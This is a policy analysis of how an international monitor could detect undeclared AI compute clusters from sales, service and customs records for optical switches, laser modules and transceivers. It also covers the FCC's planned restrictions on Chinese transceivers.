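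## What a monitor could learn from sellers of switches, modules and lasers

A monitor trying to find an undeclared cluster through its optical equipment can count retimed modules, linear modules, co-packaged switches, ELS modules and laser chips. Each has different sellers, and the buyer in a seller's records is often another manufacturer rather than a cluster owner.

### Five units against four criteria

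Nobody seems to have rated optical parts against the four criteria for a good indicator, so all the scores in this table are inferences.

| Unit | Specific to AI | Scales with accelerators | Few sellers | Hard to replace or stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retimed module | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Linear module | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| Co-packaged switch | Good | Fair | Good | Poor |
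| ELS module | Good | Good until about 2028 | Good | Fair |
| Laser chip (high-power CW) | Fair | Fair | Good outside China | Poor |

**Specific to AI.** Retimed modules score low because telecoms companies and ordinary cloud services buy them too. Linear modules score slightly higher because their reach is too short for long-distance lines, but any data centre can use them. Few buyers outside AI need a switch with 144 ports of 800G, and an ELS module is useful only to a buyer with optical engines to supply with light. Laser chips get a middling score because weaker versions go into pluggable modules.

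**Scales with accelerators.** Both kinds of module get the same score because their number per accelerator depends equally on how many switches are co-packaged. Switch counts vary with the number of ports per switch. ELS module counts are steadier, but only until designs with other ratios appear. The number of lanes per laser chip also varies between designs.

**Few sellers.** Zhongji Innolight has about 27% of the world market for data-centre transceivers, and Chinese companies ship over 70% of those at 800G and 1.6T, according to 华尔街见闻's *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？*. That market is concentrated, but many smaller companies also make both kinds of module. Complete co-packaged switches come mainly from Nvidia and from manufacturers that use Broadcom's chips. Nvidia has named only a handful of partners for its ELS modules, and Lumentum and Coherent dominate laser chips outside China.

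**Replacement and stockpiling.** Retimed modules are standard goods that store well, and they can replace linear modules. A builder can choose pluggable optics instead of co-packaged switches and ELS modules, but an owner who already has co-packaged switches needs laser modules that fit them. Laser chips are very easy to store. At one square millimetre each, the 55,296 chips for the switches in the 18,432-accelerator cluster would cover less than a sheet of A4 paper.

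The ELS module is the best item to count, but only for clusters that use co-packaged optics, which are rare in 2026. For most clusters now operating, the choice is still between counting modules and counting switches.

### What becomes easier to see

Co-packaging concentrates spending. The 27,648 modules for the switches of a pluggable cluster cost some $28 million at about $1,000 each, and the owner can divide that sum among several sellers. If the owner used 384 Q3450 switches instead, it would pay Nvidia roughly $31 to $35 million for the built-in optics alone, by Patel and colleagues' price estimates, plus the price of the switches. A bank looking for unusual purchases of AI hardware would be more likely to notice one very large payment than many medium-sized ones.

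A switch is also easier to track than a module. Manufacturers give each switch a serial number, and a large cluster contains hundreds of switches instead of tens of thousands of modules. An inspector could realistically check every switch at a site against a sales list. Checking modules would mean reading labels on finger-sized parts, many of them in cages behind dense fibre.

Lasers wear out, so the owner of a cluster with co-packaged switches keeps ordering replacements after building it. Meta's trial of Broadcom switches provides a rough estimate of how many. At 2.6 million hours between failures of a 400G port, the switches in the example cluster would have about 370 failures a year. If each failure required a new ELS module, the owner would replace about 5% of the cluster's 6,912 modules annually. Because Meta saw so few failures, the real number of failures could be anywhere from 140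 to 880 a year. Fewer modules would need replacing if engines or fibres caused some of the failures.

An order for spare ELS modules from a company with no declared co-packaged switches would therefore be suspicious. But the owner of a hidden cluster could buy five years' worth of spares at the start by ordering about 27% more modules. The spares would also be hard to notice among those a large operator buys for its declared sites. Declared sites with a million accelerators would need about 20,000 replacements a year at the same failure rate, and the hidden cluster would add less than 2% to that.

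### What becomes harder to see

When a buyer needs fewer items, a monitor has fewer chances to catch a mistake. A buyer of 46,080 modules from several sellers has to hide every sale from the monitor, while a buyer of 108 large switches might have to hide only one, though they would still need modules for the servers.

The more serious loss is that the monitor could no longer use separate transceiver purchases as an independent check on the switches. ELS modules don't restore that check, because most come installed in the switch and the monitor would see only the spares sold separately.

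Counting laser chips, further up the supply chain, solves this problem but creates another. A record that Lumentum sold a million chips to a module assembler is good evidence of how much switch capacity the industry will produce, but it gives a monitor almost no evidence about any particular cluster, because the assembler has not yet built the modules and may not know who will use them.

Estimates based on the old ratio of modules to accelerators also fail without warning, because they are too low but still believable. A monitor could catch this by applying the ratio to declared sites of known size. If it gave the wrong size there, it would probably be wrong for hidden clusters too. The test would miss the error for a hidden cluster whose owner had adopted co-packaged switches before the declared sites did.

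### Who appears as the buyer

StorageReview names the company at each stage of production for Nvidia's Spectrum-X Photonics switches, including TSMC for the silicon photonics chips and the Taiwanese company SPIL for packaging and testing. The article doesn't say who pays whom, so the buyers in this table are inferred from the order in which the companies work.

| What changes hands | Likely buyer in the seller's records | What a monitor could learn |
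|---|---|---|
| Laser chips from Lumentum | TFC, or Nvidia on its behalf | Total laser supply for ELS modules |
| ELS modules from TFC | Foxconn or Nvidia | Total port capacity of new switches |
| Packaged chips from TSMC and SPIL | Nvidia | Number of switches Nvidia can build |
| Finished switches from Foxconn | Nvidia | Exact models and quantities |
| Switches from Nvidia | Server maker, reseller or operator | Possibly the cluster's owner |
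| Complete systems from a server maker or reseller | Operator, or a company acting for it | The owner, and possibly the site |

Nobody in the first four rows needs to know where a cluster is. Nvidia's sale of the switch is the first point at which the owner's name could appear, and it may not appear there. StorageReview lists 15 companies that manufacture systems for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that these switches connect. If one of them buys the switches and resells them in a complete cluster, Nvidia's records may name only that company. A monitor would then have to collect records from all 15 and from their resellers.

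Even a sale to the operator doesn't necessarily reveal the site. Large operators have many data centres and can move equipment between them. The delivery address might be a warehouse or a rack assembler's workshop. Koopmanschap and Barten found the same gap in chip sales records.

With near-packaged optics, suppliers much further up the chain can know which operator is buying. 华尔街见闻 reports that in April 2026 Google ordered 12 million near-packaged modules for its own AI chips, 60% from Innolight and 40% from Eoptolink. Both makers would know that Google was the buyer. But an order that large must cover many sites, and the makers might deliver to the factories that build Google's machines rather than to the sites themselves.

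Repairs are probably the best remaining way to link a switch to a location. A technician has to go to the switch to replace an ELS module, and Nvidia tells many customers to contact its service staff instead of doing the work themselves. If Nvidia or its partners keep addresses with their service records, those records could show where a switch is months after the sale. The owner of a hidden cluster would have a reason not to call for service, so a monitor might also want to ask about switches that are never serviced.

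### What customs codes distinguish

Customs data are the easiest of these records for an outside government to obtain, since every country collects them at its own border, but they are the least specific. Most countries classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of six-digit codes that each country can extend with more digits.

Code 8517.62 covers machines that receive, convert and transmit data, including switching and routing equipment. Customs authorities generally put both network switches and optical transceivers there. American statistics use extra digits to separate out switches and routers, but still group transceivers with consumer products such as wireless earphones. The code doesn't distinguish an 800G module from a much slower one, or a linear module from a retimed one.

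Laser diodes belong with other semiconductor devices under heading 8541. Heading 9013, which covers lasers in general, explicitly excludes them. An ELS module is harder to classify because it contains laser diodes, coolers and control electronics. An importer could plausibly declare it as a semiconductor device, a laser, or a part for communications equipment. If importers in different countries made different choices, a monitor could not add up their figures.

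A co-packaged switch does the same job as an ordinary one, so it presumably gets the same customs code. Its higher price is weak evidence of co-packaging, because prices also vary with port count and customer discounts. A switch that crosses the border inside a complete computer system may not appear under a network code.

A customs officer could identify a co-packaged switch from the model number on the invoice, or by opening the box and looking at the front panel. Neither method works on published trade statistics, which usually give only codes, values and quantities.

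A customs union or treaty body could fix part of this by creating separate codes for co-packaged switches and ELS modules. This would cost less than most verification measures, but it would miss smuggled goods because it depends on importers declaring honestly.

### With the makers' help and without it

Suppose the parties to an agreement require manufacturers to report every sale of a co-packaged switch, with its serial number, buyer and delivery address, and require buyers to report resales. If the declared sites hold a million accelerators in two-tier networks of 512-port switches, they need about 5,900 switches. Equivalent pluggable networks would contain 2.5 million modules.

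If someone then hid the 18,432-accelerator cluster, the makers' lists would contain 108 switches, less than 2% of the total, that inspectors could not find at any declared site. A monitor estimating from module sales would have trouble detecting so small a difference, because spare parts, warehouse stock and errors in the assumed ratio would all be larger. With serial numbers, inspectors could identify each missing switch and ask its buyer what had happened to it.

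A monitor could also check makers' reports against one another. If Nvidia reported enough switches for a million ports, its suppliers should have delivered about 125,000 ELS modules for them, plus spares. A much larger delivery would suggest unreported switches. The parties would need access to companies in at least the United States, China and Taiwan, and the companies would worry about revealing their customers to competitors. To limit that risk, the makers could give their records to a neutral body that released only the discrepancies.

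If a suspected state doesn't cooperate, what a monitor can learn depends on where the state gets its equipment. A country with no optics industry has to import switches, modules and lasers, so foreign sellers hold most of the evidence. Middlemen can still hide the final user, but at least one sale takes place outside the state's control.

China is much harder to monitor through sellers because it has its own makers of switches, modules and accelerators, and nobody outside China would see the sales of a system such as Huawei's CloudMatrix.

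Foreign suppliers would still see what goes into Chinese modules. Many of the DSPs and analogue chips come from American companies such as Marvell and Broadcom, according to 华尔街见闻. But Chinese module makers sell worldwide. If they ship 70% of the nearly 63 million fast transceivers that TrendForce expects in 2026, that is about 44 million. The example cluster's 46,080 modules would be about 0.1% of them, so an American agency could count every DSP sold to China and still not notice the cluster. Linear modules have no DSPs, so this count would miss them entirely.

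Procurement records from outside China are therefore more useful for showing what Chinese industry as a whole can build than for finding one hidden site. A monitor looking for the site would have to rely more on satellites, informants and intelligence.

### The American ban on Chinese transceivers

The United States is preparing its own controls on optical equipment to protect its data centres from espionage and sabotage. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, has taken this up in two measures that are easy to confuse.

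One is already final. *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an FCC order of 22 July, bars the authorisation of new devices that contain "logic-bearing" parts from companies on the commission's Covered List. The list names suppliers, including Huawei and ZTE, and kinds of equipment that the US government considers a security risk. A part is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses per second.

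Innolight, Eoptolink and TFC are not on the list, so the rule does not stop their sales (华尔街见闻; Lee, 2026, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*). If the government added them later, their retimed modules would clearly count as logic-bearing because they contain a DSP. Their linear modules probably would too, since they need some digital control electronics. Bare laser chips use no digital techniques and would seem to fall outside the rule. These are inferences from the definition, which the FCC has left its engineering office to clarify.

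The other measure is the planned ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers. Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) cited four people familiar with the plan, who said in August that the FCC was drafting the ban and that officials hoped to publish it before the end of the year. It would take effect on publication, but the FCC could still change or abandon it.

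Microsoft and other companies were pressing the administration to drop its plan to ban Chinese optical modules, according to a Reuters report of 10 November relayed in *美国要禁中国光模块，微软先急了，白宫已经被厂商“围攻* (王, 2026). They argued that American firms had already bought AI chips that would sit idle without transceivers. Cignal AI estimated that manufacturers elsewhere would need years to replace what the leading Chinese makers supply. A week later, the FCC was still pushing ahead despite objections from Amazon, Google and Meta, according to a Reuters dispatch that chen陳小群 (2026) quoted on a Chinese stock forum.

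#### Whether it would create useful records

A ban of this kind would work through equipment authorisation, which most electronic devices need before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that models authorised before a ban can normally still enter the country, while any new model or variant needs a new authorisation. Producers can apply for an exemption.

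An FCC authorisation would therefore show that a company may sell a certain 1.6T module, but not how many it sold or to whom. Many devices don't appear in the FCC's database because their suppliers can declare themselves that the devices meet the rules. Suppliers can generally do this for equipment without a radio transmitter, which includes most network switches.

Some of the FCC's further proposals would supply the technical details. The commission has asked whether applicants for certification, its stricter form of authorisation, should have to list the maker and place of production of every component or only of a few critical parts, and it named optical transceivers as an example. Applicants would have to report changes within 30 days. The law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components* (2026), adds that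 self-declared devices would get a registration number on a public FCC website. Comments closed on 21 September, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*.

A parts list for a co-packaged switch could be quite valuable to a monitor. It might identify the maker of the ELS modules and, if it gave quantities, how many each switch contains. A monitor needs that number to estimate the number of ports from laser sales, and it will become harder to guess as designs multiply. But the list would not include buyers' names, so to find a hidden cluster, a monitor would have to combine it with sales records that the FCC does not propose to collect.

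The ban could also make purchases harder to interpret. As soon as the plan became public, *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely* (Schuman, 2026) raised the possibility that data-centre operators should stock up. If they did, a surge in orders would reflect stockpiling rather than new clusters. Duplicate orders during the current shortage already cause the same problem.

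#### Whether it would split the market

If American data centres stopped buying Chinese modules, each side would know less about the other's equipment, but China would probably lose more. Chinese authorities could estimate how fast the United States is building by inspecting Innolight's and Eoptolink's books, while American agencies have no comparable source of information on Chinese clusters. An agreement has to reassure both parties, and a ban on Chinese modules would remove one of the few independent checks China has on American declarations.

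The research firm Counterpoint doubts that anyone can divide the market so cleanly. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes its analyst Neil Shah, who argues that the AI industry worldwide still relies on Chinese makers to build at scale. These makers have also expanded outside China. Innolight has expanded in Thailand and Malaysia since 2024, and its plants outside China could meet American demand by 2025, according to 华尔街见闻. TFC's Singapore subsidiary owns 35% of a new joint venture that will sell optics everywhere except mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

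The effect of an FCC ban on Chinese modules would depend on whether it defined "Chinese" by place of production or by producer. If it went by place of production, Innolight could still supply American customers from Thailand, and its headquarters in China would still know about the orders. A ban by producer would end those sales too. In July the FCC proposed to treat a company as a producer if it controls any major stage of a device's creation, including design. Under that definition, a module designed in China and built in Thailand would count as the Chinese company's product.

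As new factories open, some records would gradually move to the United States. In October the American company Starman and Taiwan's Gemtek announced plans to invest $45 million in making 800G and 1.6T modules there, 王 reports. A ban might also push buyers towards co-packaged switches, since an ELS module neither sends nor receives data and so may not count as a transceiver. In that case, Chinese authorities would no longer see the module sales but would still see the lasers for as long as TFC assembles them.

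### How this compares with tracking the chips

Counting accelerators avoids most of these problems, because the count doesn't depend on the number of network tiers or the kind of optics. If the parties have the political will to register every co-packaged switch, they could probably also track every accelerator from the factory, as Scher and Thiergart recommend, and they would learn much more from doing so.

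Counting network equipment adds evidence that accelerators are working together. A company with 18,432 unexplained accelerators might have them in storage or in small servers across a country. If it also has 384 unexplained high-speed switches, it has probably built a cluster.

Switch records could also limit how many unaccounted-for accelerators might be connected in full-speed two-tier networks. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million accelerators to remain unaccounted for after further research. Suppose a monitor could account for all but 1,000 of the 144-port switches ever made. At three switch ports per accelerator, the missing switches could connect at most 48,000 accelerators in such networks. The rest of the million would have to be outside these networks, or use slower links, copper, or switches from makers the monitor could not see. Those exceptions are large, especially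 in China, but chip records alone could not set any such limit.

Sales of co-packaged switches would also be less independent as evidence, because they are closely tied to accelerator sales. Nvidia sells both the most widely used accelerators and the co-packaged switches that connect them, TSMC makes chips for both, and the same server makers often deliver them together. A smuggler who can get the accelerators may get the switches from the same source. Pluggable modules are a flawed indicator, but they usually come from other suppliers.
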